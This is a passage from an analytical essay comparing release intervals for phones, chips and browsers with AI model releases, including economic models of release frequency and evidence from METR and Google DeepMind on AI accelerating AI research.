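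An ambitious design is at least as plausible an explanation. The Note 7's battery had 17 percent more capacity than the Note 5's, but the phone's outer volume was only about 1 percent greater. Instrumental's *Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Teardown* argues that the phone's design must have been at fault, because Samsung could otherwise have kept the product and fitted a new battery. Samsung did sell refurbished Note 7s with a smaller battery in July 2017, which suggests that the phone was usable with a less ambitious battery. Instrumental sells inspection technology to manufacturers, so it has an interest in faults that inspection could catch.

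More time for ordinary testing might not have exposed the problem. About one in 20,000 of the recalled US phones was reported to have overheated. At that rate, Samsung would have needed to test about 60,000 phones under similar conditions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. But White found the corner damage in every battery from the first maker that his team and Samsung examined, so looking inside a few batteries could have revealed it, even without a later launch.

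Haste could still have contributed in ways that release dates don't show. One supplier told Lee and Lee that Samsung repeatedly changed its specifications and that some employees slept in the office to save time. Fitting more new features into the same 364 days also makes the schedule tighter.

There is better evidence that haste caused the second fault. White's team found nothing wrong with the second maker's early batteries. Claims Journal links the defects in later ones to a quick increase in production for the replacement phones. But that rush was a response to the first recall, not an attempt to beat the iPhone.

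Samsung took longer to release its next phones. The Galaxy S8 came out 406 days after the S7, and the Note 8 came out 392 days after the Note 7. Samsung then returned to its usual season, as Apple later did after its 2020 delay, and launched the Galaxy S9 only 329 days after the S8.

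## What sets the pace of new processors and GPUs?

Chipmakers release new processors and GPUs about once a year, much like phone makers, but a new underlying design usually takes about two years. Design, test production and manufacturing take most of that time. A firm can release chips more often by developing several at once or by selling improved versions of an existing design, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, does both.

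### Why a new chip takes years

Nvidia's chief scientist David Kirk said around 2004, in Channel Insider's *nVidia Guru David Kirk Answers Your Questions*, that a GPU takes about 18 to 24 months from concept to delivery. Engineers first choose the architecture, meaning the kinds of circuits on the chip and how they share work and memory. They describe the circuits in a specialised programming language and simulate them to find faults. Then they lay out every transistor and wire, and send the design to a factory.

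The factory makes a set of masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the circuits onto silicon wafers layer by layer. Each wafer takes about three months at a leading factory. If the first test chips have a fault in their circuits, engineers must correct the masks and wait for another batch, so two rounds of corrections can add half a year. Mozilla, by contrast, can release an urgent Firefox fix within days.

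Faults can also delay a chip after its announcement. In May 2024, Nvidia expected to start shipping its new Blackwell GPUs in its second quarter and to increase production in its third, according to Manufacturing Dive. But too few of the chips worked, so Nvidia changed a mask and delayed the increase to the fourth quarter.

Even a correct design needs a reliable manufacturing process, the set of machines and steps that a factory uses. Chipmakers call the share of chips that work the yield. A simple model of it is

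Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. When a process is new and D is 1, about 37 percent of chips with an area of 1 cm² work. Once D has fallen to 0.1, about 90 percent do. For a chip of 8 cm², the same improvement raises the yield from 0.03 percent to 45 percent.

The largest AI GPUs contain chips of about that size. The limit for current printing equipment is 8.58 cm², according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026). Makers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and sell the rest, so real yields are higher than the model's estimates. Still, a big GPU needs a more mature process than a small phone chip, which is one reason phone chips often use a new process first.

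Development is also expensive. Around 2010, Nvidia wrote that a chip based on its new Fermi architecture took hundreds of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The first Fermi GPU had three billion transistors, and a Blackwell GPU has 208 billion.

A new chip factory can cost billions of dollars and take years to build. The plant in Fine's example from 1996 cost Intel about a billion dollars. In 2022, Intel announced two factories in Ohio for more than $20 billion and expected production to begin in 2025. In 2025, it postponed the first one to 2030 or 2031. Nvidia avoids this expense by paying the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips, but it can't use a new manufacturing process until TSMC has one ready.

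Chipmakers overlap their projects, as Mozilla and the phone makers do. Kirk said that Nvidia had people working on two or three generations at any time. In a more recent example, Nvidia plans to cut the interval between its central processors (CPUs) from four years to two, probably by adding a second design team, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026).

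### Moore's law and tick-tock

Moore's law is a claim about an interval. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He revised the forecast in 1975 to a doubling about every two years. If a chip has N₀ transistors today, a comparable chip t years from now should have

N = N₀ × 2^(t/2)

The forecast that transistor counts would double every two years held up well. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years for 50 years gives 77 billion, and Apple's M1 Max, from 2021, has 57 billion. The doubling time was therefore just over two years, although part of the growth came from larger chips rather than smaller transistors.

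Moore's law held partly because chipmakers and their suppliers planned around it. An equipment maker that expected the next manufacturing process in two years had a deadline for its own machines. But the law describes a rate of improvement and doesn't determine how often a firm releases products.

In 2007, Intel adopted a schedule called "tick-tock", which split each two-year step into two yearly products. The first, the tick, moved an existing design to a new manufacturing process with smaller transistors, and the tock then introduced a new design on that process. Intel's engineers didn't have to find the faults in a new design and a new process at the same time.

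The table shows when the first chips of each family came out. The process names, in nanometres (nm), once referred to the size of parts of a transistor but are now little more than labels.

| First chips | Processor family | Step | Process | Months since previous family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Penryn | tick | 45 nm | – |
| November 2008 | Nehalem | tock | 45 nm | 12 |
| January 2010 | Westmere | tick | 32 nm | 14 |
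| January 2011 | Sandy Bridge | tock | 32 nm | 12 |
| April 2012 | Ivy Bridge | tick | 22 nm | 15 |
| June 2013 | Haswell | tock | 22 nm | 14 |
| September 2014 | Broadwell | tick | 14 nm | 15 |
| August 2015 | Skylake | tock | 14 nm | 11 |

Families came 13 months apart on average, so Intel kept fairly close to its yearly schedule. But the ticks came 26, 27 and then 29 months apart. In July 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that a new process now took closer to two and a half years than two.

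In early 2016, Intel replaced tick-tock with a cycle of three steps: a new process, a new architecture and then an optimisation, meaning an improved version of both. With one product a year, each process would last three years instead of two.

### The 10-nanometre delay

Intel missed the slower schedule too. It had once planned to have 10 nm chips by about 2016, and under the three-step cycle they were due in 2017. In 2018, it shipped a single low-end 10 nm laptop processor in small numbers. Ice Lake, its first 10 nm family to ship in volume, launched in August 2019, almost five years after the first 14 nm chips.

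Intel had set itself the unusually hard target of fitting 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, rather than the usual two. It also had to print the smallest features with older equipment, which required several exposures for a single layer. Each additional exposure could introduce defects, and yields stayed too low for mass production.

Intel's target was physically achievable, since TSMC began mass production on a process of similar density, which it called 7 nm, in 2018. The delay was Intel's rather than the whole industry's, and a less ambitious step might well have kept closer to the schedule.

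Despite the delay, Intel kept launching a new generation of Core processors every year. It introduced the seventh in 2016, the eighth in 2017 and the ninth in 2018, nearly all of them on improved versions of the 14 nm process. Its mainstream desktop processors stayed on 14 nm until November 2021. Between the seventh and ninth generations, Intel raised the maximum number of cores (the units that run programs) in its mainstream desktop range from four to eight, but its core design changed little between 2015 and 2019.

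Intel kept releasing products about once a year while the time between its new manufacturing processes doubled, so a regular release interval is weak evidence of steady technical progress.

### Nvidia's six-month cycle

Nvidia released graphics chips much more often in the late 1990s than it does now. Its first chip, the NV1, failed commercially, partly because it drew curved surfaces while Microsoft's new DirectX software used triangles. According to *Before DirectX* (2011), a blog post on the company's history, Nvidia then adopted a six-month product cycle, at least partly so that if one product failed, another would soon be ready.

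Nvidia announced its next chip, the RIVA 128, in the spring of 1997. By April 2000 it had added the RIVA 128ZX, TNT, TNT2, GeForce 256 and GeForce2, an average of about one chip every seven months. Not all were new designs. The TNT2's architecture was similar to the TNT's, and it was 10 to 17 percent faster at the same clock speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *The History of Nvidia GPUs*. A newer manufacturing process also allowed Nvidia to run the TNT2 at a higher clock speed.

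Nvidia is much more likely to have designed the RIVA 128 in response to Microsoft's DirectX than to rival products. IEEE Computer Society notes that the chip came out 18 months after DirectX, which fits Kirk's estimate that a GPU takes 18 months or more to develop. TechSpot's *History of the GPU* describes the chip as Nvidia's reply to new products from ATI and 3DLabs a month earlier. If Kirk's estimate is right, Nvidia can't have designed it in response to them, though their launches may have affected when Nvidia announced it.

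Nvidia could also keep to a short cycle for a technical reason. In *The Dawn Of Nvidia's Technology*, Rosenthal (2025) describes a system he helped design as one of the company's early engineers. Programs sent requests to what looked like a set of standard components, rather than directly to the chip's circuits. Nvidia's software, the resource manager, then assigned each request to either a circuit or a piece of code.

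If a feature of a new chip was missing or broken, Nvidia could imitate it in software and ship the chip on time, though the feature ran more slowly. Rosenthal quotes Tae Kim's book *The Nvidia Way* as saying that an unfinished feature would have delayed most rivals. The method resembles a browser's release train, in which a late feature doesn't hold up the release. Nvidia's method works only for features that software can replace, so it would not have helped Intel with its 10 nm process.

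Nvidia has since released new gaming GPU series less often. From the GeForce 10 series in May 2016 to the GeForce 50 series in January 2025, a new series came out every 26 months on average. This slowdown fits Fine's suggestion about maturing industries.

### The "one-year rhythm"

Since 2020, Nvidia has introduced a new architecture about every two years for its data-centre GPUs, which AI labs use to train and run models. The Hindu lists Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. The table gives the month Nvidia formally introduced each one, along with the architectures before and after.

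| Architecture | Introduced | Months since previous |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | May 2017 | – |
| Ampere | May 2020 | 36 |
| Hopper | March 2022 | 22 |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | 24 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | 22 |

In May 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company was now "on a one-year rhythm". *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026* (King and Savov, 2024) reported that the plan he presented in June had an improved Blackwell Ultra coming in 2025 and the new Rubin platform in 2026. The wait from Blackwell to Rubin was therefore still about two years, although many people had taken his remark to mean that Nvidia would halve the interval between generations.

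The yearly schedule wasn't entirely new either. The Next Platform found the first sign of it in a roadmap from October 2023, and Nvidia announced the H200, a Hopper GPU with more and faster memory, that November. Constellation Research's *Nvidia outlines roadmap including Rubin GPU platform, new Arm-based CPU Vera* described a pattern of new platforms in even years and updates in odd ones, and compared it to phone makers following a big release with a smaller one.

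Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap continued this alternation. The table combines the roadmap with The Next Platform's figures for each GPU's computing speed in petaflops. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The figures are for FP4, a low-precision number format that speeds up AI work.

| Year | GPU | New architecture? | FP4 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Blackwell | yes | 10 |
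| 2025 | Blackwell Ultra | no | 15 |
| 2026 | Rubin | yes | 50 |
| 2027 (planned) | Rubin Ultra | no | 100 |
| 2028 (planned) | Feynman | yes | – |

Rubin Ultra will be twice as fast as Rubin because Nvidia plans to put four chips in each package instead of two. Each chip would provide 25 petaflops in both products. Doubling the chips per package helps customers with limited space, but it doesn't require a new chip design, and customers have to pay for twice as much silicon.

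By the definition used here, Nvidia introduces a new generation every two years. Nvidia (2026) used the word more loosely in describing its "annual cadence of delivering a new generation of AI supercomputers". The phrase is easier to defend for whole systems than for GPUs, because Nvidia also replaces network chips, processors and racks (the cabinets that hold the computers), and not all of them change in the same year.

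Publishing a roadmap years ahead helps customers plan. The Next Platform points out that Nvidia's customers have to coordinate money, land, power and cooling with the arrival of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* likewise says that Nvidia shares details early because data centres need long planning. A fixed release interval would be useful to these customers even if Nvidia had no serious rival, and Nvidia already dominated the market when it adopted that schedule.

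### What shipped in 2026

Nvidia has kept to its schedule so far. When it launched Rubin in January 2026, it said the chips were in full production and that partners would sell products containing them in the second half of the year. Nvidia later counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries working on assembling the systems. In November, it reported that the main Rubin system, the 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, had shipped.

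Rubin brought in $20 billion for Nvidia in the quarter to 25 October, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That was about 19 percent of the company's data-centre revenue. The rest came from older systems and other products, so a new generation takes over gradually even when demand is very strong.

Next year's schedule is less certain. In July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, a new rack that would connect 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, had slipped to 2028. Huang had shown the system on stage only a few months earlier. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to problems with a large circuit board inside the rack and says Nvidia dropped a stopgap version after customers objected. *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (The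 News International, 2026) puts the delay at more than 12 months.

Nvidia responded that its roadmap was intact, but Huang did not address the reported delay, as Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, repeated in November that the roadmap was on track. The reported delay and Nvidia's statements could both be true if Nvidia sells Rubin Ultra in its existing racks in 2027. The GPU would then arrive on time, but customers would wait longer for much of the improvement to the surrounding system.

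### Did AMD keep up?

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced its own yearly schedule within two weeks of Huang's remark to investors. The announcement came a day after Nvidia presented its roadmap at the Computex trade show, according to Constellation Research's *AMD outlines new GPUs, Instinct accelerators with annual cadence*. AMD (2024) promised the MI325X for late 2024, the MI350 series for 2025 and the MI400 series for 2026.

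AMD has met all three dates. It launched the MI300X in December 2023 and the MI325X ten months later, in October 2024 (AMD, 2024). The MI350 series followed in June 2025. The MI455X, from the MI400 series, began shipping in volume in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). By November, customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were running AMD's first Helios racks.

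AMD has arguably exceeded Nvidia's pace. The MI325X was an update with more memory, but AMD planned new architectures in consecutive years for the MI350 and MI400 series, while Nvidia's roadmap has no new architectures two years in a row. The comparison is rough, however, because each firm decides what to call a new architecture. The interval before the MI455X was also somewhat longer than a year.

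AMD can't have designed the first of these chips in response to Nvidia's announcement, though it may have timed its own announcement as an answer. If a GPU takes at least 18 months to develop, a chip due in late 2024 was in development by the middle of 2023, before Nvidia's yearly schedule appeared on any public roadmap. Only the MI400 series was far enough from release in June 2024 that AMD could have planned much of it after Huang's remark.

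### The gigahertz race

AMD and Intel launched processors even closer together in March 2000. On 6 March, AMD announced an Athlon processor with a clock speed of 1 gigahertz (GHz), or a billion cycles per second. Intel announced a 1 GHz Pentium III two days later.

The 1 GHz models were faster versions of processors that both firms had introduced in 1999, so they count as point releases rather than new generations. Chips made to the same design differ slightly in the speed they can sustain, so makers test them and sell the fastest at a higher price. As engineers refine the manufacturing process, more chips pass at high speeds.

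Intel seems to have changed its plans because of AMD. It went straight from an 800 megahertz (MHz) Pentium III to a 1,000 MHz (1 GHz) one, and released the 850, 866 and 933 MHz versions later, in March and May. If Intel had simply been selling faster chips as they became available, it would have released them in ascending order. The 1 GHz chip was also scarce for months, so Intel probably announced it before it could make many.

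The race increased clock speeds more than it increased performance. The fastest Athlon went from 650 MHz in August 1999 to 1,000 MHz seven months later, a rise of 54 percent. But the 1,000 MHz model's cache, a small store of data the processor needs often, ran at only a third of the processor's speed. At 333 MHz, it was slightly slower than the 850 MHz model's cache, which ran at 340 MHz.

On 31 July 2000, Intel launched a 1.13 GHz Pentium III that didn't work reliably. Reviewers, including Thomas Pabst of Tom's Hardware, found that it failed in some tests, such as compiling the core of the Linux operating system. Intel confirmed that certain programs could make the chip fail at certain temperatures, and recalled it on 28 August. Few customers had received one. Intel didn't sell a 1.13 GHz Pentium III again until 2001.

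The evidence that haste caused this fault is stronger than it is for Samsung's Galaxy Note 7. Intel kept selling slower versions of the same processor, which worked, so the problem was the clock speed it had chosen for this one. A few reviewers found the fault within weeks using ordinary software, which suggests that longer testing would have caught it. Intel could have waited for a better manufacturing process, as it eventually did.

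Competition brought forward the fastest versions of existing chips by months at most, but it could not do the same for a new design. Intel's next new design, the Pentium 4, came out in November 2000 after years of development that began well before the race to 1 GHz.

### How long AI labs use each chip

If AI labs needed a new chip for every generation of models, the chip schedule would limit how often they could release new models. Epoch AI tested how closely the two are linked by measuring each AI chip's frontier lifespan, which is the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as "frontier" if, when published, it was among the ten models trained with the most computing power.

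Chips from Nvidia's V100 (2017) onwards had a median lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Older chips had a median of 2.6 years. Each newer design was also used to train an average of 9.3 frontier models, compared with 2.1 for each older design.

The 3.9-year median comes from only five chip designs. Epoch left out any chip that had trained a frontier model within the previous seven months, because labs might still use it to train another. This could bias the median downward, since the chips that last longest are the most likely to still be in use. However, labs often publish a model weeks or months after training ends, which makes the measured lifespans slightly too long. Epoch could not identify which chips trained 24 frontier models, but judged that only nine of these models could affect the result.

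With a new chip architecture every two years and a lifespan of about four years per chip, labs would typically be using two architectures for their largest models at any time. Labs release models far more often than new architectures appear. At its recent average of one release every 58 days, OpenAI would release about 25 models in its main GPT line during the life of one chip. About four of those would be whole-number versions, which each lab releases about once a year.

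Model releases don't have to wait for new chips. A lab can train a better model on the kind of chips it already has by using more of them, training for longer or improving its methods. New chips mainly make training cheaper. Nvidia says that Rubin can train some large models with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. In principle, a lab could get the same computing power from four times as many Blackwell GPUs if it had the money, space and electricity.

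Those limits are why chip generations still matter to the largest training runs. A lab that has used all the power available at a site can't add more GPUs there, so replacing them with more efficient ones may be its best way to train a much larger model. Epoch's study measures when labs stop using a chip for frontier training, not how soon they start, so it can't show how often a new chip made a model possible.

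Nvidia's yearly releases could also shorten these lifespans, since faster improvement might lead labs to retire chips from frontier training sooner. The five chips in Epoch's median came out before the "one-year rhythm". A shortage of new chips would lead labs to keep older ones in frontier training longer. Even after a chip's last frontier run, labs can use it to train smaller models and answer users' requests.

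## Does a fast release pace show close competition?

A fast release pace is weak evidence of close competition, because a firm with no serious rival can also profit from releasing often. Google halved Chrome's release interval when Chrome had about 69 percent of desktop browser use, and Nvidia moved to yearly products while it dominated the market for AI chips. Rivalry shortens some intervals, as it did for Firefox, but cheaper development and growing demand can too. AI labs may also be speeding up because their own models help with research.

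### How often should a firm release?

Druehl and colleagues built a mathematical model of how often a firm should release a new product. Every release costs money to develop and takes sales from the firm's own recent product. If the firm waits, it loses the extra money that some buyers would have paid for better technology. The best interval between releases balances these losses.

A much simpler model shows how the balance works. Suppose that a firm sells only its newest version. Each version earns $30 million in its first month and s million dollars less in every later month, and the next version costs C million dollars to develop. If the firm releases every τ months, its average monthly profit in millions of dollars is

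30 − s(τ − 1)/2 − C/τ

The middle term grows with the interval because the firm spends more of its time selling an old product. The last term shrinks because each version's cost is spread over more months. Profit is highest when

τ = √(2C/s)

The table gives the average monthly profit at three intervals, in millions of dollars.

| Cost of a release (C) | Monthly fall in profit (s) | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | Best interval |
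|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.5 | 22.75 | 24.25 | 22.75 | 12 months |
| 36 | 1 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 17 | 8.5 months |
| 9 | 0.5 | 27.25 | 26.5 | 23.9 | 6 months |

Rivals could cause the change in the second row by making each version lose its appeal sooner. The change in the third row requires only cheaper development, which can happen without rivals. An outsider who saw only that the firm was releasing versions more often could not tell which change was responsible.

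### A fuller model without rivals

Druehl and colleagues assume that development cost depends on the time available. Rushing is expensive, but so is a very slow project, because people lose know-how and motivation or move to other work. Each release costs

D[dτ + 1/(e^(dτ) − 1)]

where τ is again the interval in months, D sets the overall level of cost and d determines which interval is cheapest. The cost is lowest when dτ is about 0.96. If d is 0.02, the cheapest interval is therefore about 48 months, and if d is 0.08, it is about 12.

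The other main terms describe the market. The profit on each unit falls by a fraction b every month. The coefficient p measures customers' tendency to buy a new product independently, and q measures their tendency to imitate earlier buyers. The larger the sum of p and q, the faster a new version replaces the old one. The potential market grows at a monthly rate g, but the firm can reach the additional customers only by releasing a new version.

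In one worked case, d is 0.02, unit profit falls by 1 percent a month and the market grows by 0.5 percent a month. Even though the firm has no rivals, its best release interval is 29 months, well short of the cheapest interval of 48 months. Each release costs about 17 percent more to develop at the shorter interval, but the firm more than recovers the difference.

Druehl and colleagues repeated the calculation for 2,187 combinations of conditions. In 74 of them, the firm's best choice was never to replace its first product. In the rest, the best interval between releases ranged from 8 months to 5.6 years, with a median of 20 months. The table uses their regression results to estimate how much each condition would affect a firm that otherwise released every 20 months.

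| Change in conditions | New best interval |
|---|---|
| New versions spread much faster (p + q rises from 0.1 to 0.8) | about 13 months |
| Cheapest development interval falls from 48 months to 12 | about 13 months |
| Market growth rises from zero to 1 percent a month | about 15 months |
| Monthly fall in unit profit rises from 1 percent to 5 percent | about 16 months |

Small differences in development cost can greatly change the best release pace for a firm. Druehl and colleagues found that changing the shape of the cost curve could alter the best pace by more than 50 percent even when it altered the cost by only about 10 percent. A firm that becomes slightly better at development might therefore start releasing much more often.

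Competition enters this model only indirectly. Druehl and colleagues expect that rivals would make unit profits fall faster and so shorten the best interval, though this has the smallest effect of the four changes in the table. They also cite a model by Carrillo (2004) in which a faster fall in profits lengthens the interval unless early revenue rises to compensate. If profits disappear soon enough, a new version can't earn back its development cost. In their results, unit profit fell at the fastest rate in 57 of the 74 cases where the firm never released a second product.

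The model in *New-Product Strategy and Industry Clockspeed* (Souza, Bayus and Wagner, 2004) did include competition, along with uncertain demand and the costs of development, production and inventory. The paper found that firms should release more often when their industry's clockspeed is faster. It defined clockspeed as the rate at which prices fall, because defining it by the release interval would have made the finding circular. But prices can fall because production gets cheaper as well as because rivals undercut each other, so a fast clockspeed doesn't show close competition either. In a separate 2004 model of two competing firms, Souza found that firms released more often when they were quicker to learn how to manufacture their products.

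### Would Intel have improved faster without AMD?

Models like these show what firms should do in theory, but they don't measure how much competition affects firms in practice. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated that effect for PC processors, a market that Intel and AMD dominated.

Goettler and Gordon built a model in which Intel and AMD repeatedly choose their prices and how much to invest in better processors. PC owners decide when to upgrade, knowing that processors will be better and cheaper if they wait. Goettler and Gordon fitted the model to industry data, then removed AMD and calculated what Intel would have done alone.

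Without AMD, processor quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster, which is a small difference. If quality was rising by 40 percent a year with both firms in the market, for example, Intel alone would have raised it by about 42 percent. AMD still benefited customers, because without it higher prices would have cost them $12 billion a year.

A monopolist can have reasons to improve its products, and even to do so faster than it would with a competitor. Processors last for years, so Intel also competed with the ones it had already sold. Owners had no reason to buy a new one unless it was clearly better. A monopolist can also charge more for each improvement, which makes research more profitable. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that market power could encourage innovation in this way.

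Goettler and Gordon also simulated a market in which Intel shut AMD out of half of the sales. Customers were better off than under full competition because the benefits of faster improvement compounded over time. Competition therefore partly hindered progress in this industry, although the result depends on the model's assumptions about how the firms would have behaved, since nobody has observed Intel without AMD. An effect as small as 4.2 percent is better evidence that competition made little difference to progress than that it slowed it.

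The study also measures improvement rather than launch dates. Intel seems to have released its processors out of order because it was racing AMD to 1 GHz. Rivalry can move launches by months without changing how much processors improve over a decade.

AI may be an industry where competition matters more. Goettler and Gordon found that competition increases innovation if customers care a lot about quality and little about price, or if the market is growing fast. Demand for AI is growing very fast, and many businesses pay extra for the strongest model. Customers also rent access to AI models instead of owning them, so a lab without rivals would not have to persuade anyone to replace an old purchase, which is one of the main pressures on a monopolist to improve its product.

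### PC models that only seemed to have shorter lives

It's worth checking that an industry's release intervals have shortened before asking whether competition is the cause. By the 1990s, many people in the computer industry assumed that product lives were getting shorter. *An Analysis of Product Lifetimes in a Technologically Dynamic Industry* (Bayus, 1998) tested this assumption using desktop PCs introduced between 1974 and 1992.

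He found that neither individual models nor the technologies they were based on had become shorter-lived. PC makers had often launched additional models that used existing technology, rather than systematically replacing their models sooner.

A firm that widens its range launches more models, even if each one stays on sale for as long as before. Competition might well explain the wider range, but the firm would not be replacing its models any faster.

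*Beating the Clock*, which put the life of a PC model at about three months in 1999, could still be right, because Bayus's data ended seven years earlier. But his result is a reason for caution about AI's release pace, because AI labs have also expanded their ranges. Anthropic, for example, appears to release models about twice as often if one counts Opus and Fable together rather than separately.

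### Dominant firms that sped up

Companies can shorten their release intervals even without close competition, as Google did with Chrome. When Google adopted a six-week cycle in 2010, Chrome had at most about a tenth of all browser use and was trying to catch up with Internet Explorer and Firefox. By the time Google adopted a two-week cycle in 2026, Chrome was far ahead of every rival.

Nvidia also sped up its releases while its market position was strong. On the day in May 2024 when Huang described the "one-year rhythm", the company reported a gross margin of 78.4 percent, so it kept more than three-quarters of its revenue after the direct costs of what it sold. Heavy pressure from rivals would normally force a firm to cut its prices, which would lower its margin. Nvidia's customers wanted more chips than it could supply, so each improved product had willing buyers. In Druehl and colleagues'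 model, a growing market like this one shortens the best interval between releases, even for a monopolist.

However, a firm with a large market share can still have reason to fear rivals. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2011) studied hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and described two opposing pressures on established firms. They have a reason to delay a new product, because it would displace their existing one, and a reason to hurry, because a rival might release one first. Google and Nvidia both face potential challengers. OpenAI launched a browser, Atlas, in October 2025, and Google and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, design their own AI chips.

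Fear of such challengers may well have influenced both schedules. But if a short interval between releases can result from either close competition or a leader protecting a very large lead, it can't show how close the competition is.

A long interval between releases doesn't show that competition is weak. Apple and Samsung have competed for buyers of expensive phones for more than 15 years, and both still release their main models about once a year. Apple also releases a major version of Safari only once a year, although Chrome and Firefox now have about 26.

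### When rivals do set the pace

Firefox is the best example for the view that rivalry makes firms release faster. Mozilla adopted Chrome's six-week interval about a year after Google did. After Google announced a two-week interval, Mozilla adopted it at almost the same time as Google. Mozilla's choice of the same interval so soon after Google is evidence that it was responding to Google, but a short interval alone would not be. If Mozilla had moved from six weeks to five while Chrome's schedule stayed the same, there would be little reason to attribute the change to Google.

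Mozilla followed Google's release schedule both times, but their browsers were close competitors only the first time. Firefox still had more users than Chrome in early 2011, but by 2026 it was far behind. Mozilla's second move is therefore evidence that it still competes with Chrome, but not that the two are evenly matched. Similarly, AMD announced yearly AI chips within two weeks of Huang's remark, even though Nvidia dominated the market.

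### AI that helps to build AI

AI labs may be releasing models faster partly because AI has sped up their own research. In the simple model, this would lower C, the cost of each release, and shorten the best interval between releases even if rivals did nothing new. It could also raise s, because a lab's newest model would lose its appeal sooner if rivals' research sped up too. AI assistance and competition could therefore reinforce each other.

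Mollick suggested in June 2026 that this was already happening at OpenAI and Anthropic. SwiftAlerts' release counts fit his suggestion but can't establish the cause, because both labs also began selling more models at once and may have split the same progress into smaller releases.

Better evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after more than eleven weeks of work at the company. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

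METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate relies on scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower, because it covers only well-specified tasks, and a model could improve more at these than at open-ended work. METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. METR thought Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

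AI's share of the speed-up is even less certain. METR tentatively estimated it at about 80 percent, as Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then without AI Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

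This faster progress could account for all of the increase in how often Anthropic released Opus models, but probably not for the full increase in its launches once Fable models are counted. Its recent Opus models came out about 1.5 times as often as the first few. If progress was 1.9 times as fast, the step from one Opus model to the next would have been about a quarter larger than before. With Fable models included, Anthropic released models about 2.6 times as often, and each step would have been about a quarter smaller. These figures are rough because the periods don't match exactly.

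Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's assessment supports AI assistance as the main cause of the speed-up, and the redactions show that Anthropic takes its rivals seriously. Outsiders can't check the redacted evidence, so they have to rely on METR's judgment for much of this.

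By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research but that humans remained involved.

The two findings are compatible because speeding up one part of a project may save little time overall. Suppose a new model takes 100 days: 40 for programming and 60 for training, testing and decisions. If AI makes programming five times as fast, programming takes 8 days and the whole project takes 68. Even instant programming would leave 60 days of other work. A lab could therefore use AI for most of its code and still release its largest models at nearly the same pace.

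Google's position became less clear a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he also credited it for a faster launch schedule. Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the remarks to the Financial Times and says he linked the approach to Google's improved standing among AI labs.

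AI assistance may have increased between the two statements, or "major factor" may refer to an effect too small to count as significant in the report. The report is stronger evidence because Google based it on an assessment of its research, while the company's chief had a reason to emphasise how advanced its methods are in an interview about its recent success.

Google's launch schedule doesn't settle whether competition is close. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, or one every 12 days on average. But Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon belong to the same generation and offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their launch dates are weak evidence of how long a generation takes to develop. Google released Argon 236 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, the previous model in its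 top line. How long Google takes to replace Argon will better show whether AI has shortened its development time.

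## Is AI's release pace unusual by these baselines?

AI labs release top models far more often than phone makers and chipmakers release new products, but less often than Google and Mozilla release browser versions. Each lab releases about one whole-number version a year, as Apple does with its main iPhones. AI release dates are much less regular than those in the other industries. Recent record-setting models have beaten the previous record by only about two points on average, which is less than the uncertainty in a single score.

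### The case that AI is unusually fast

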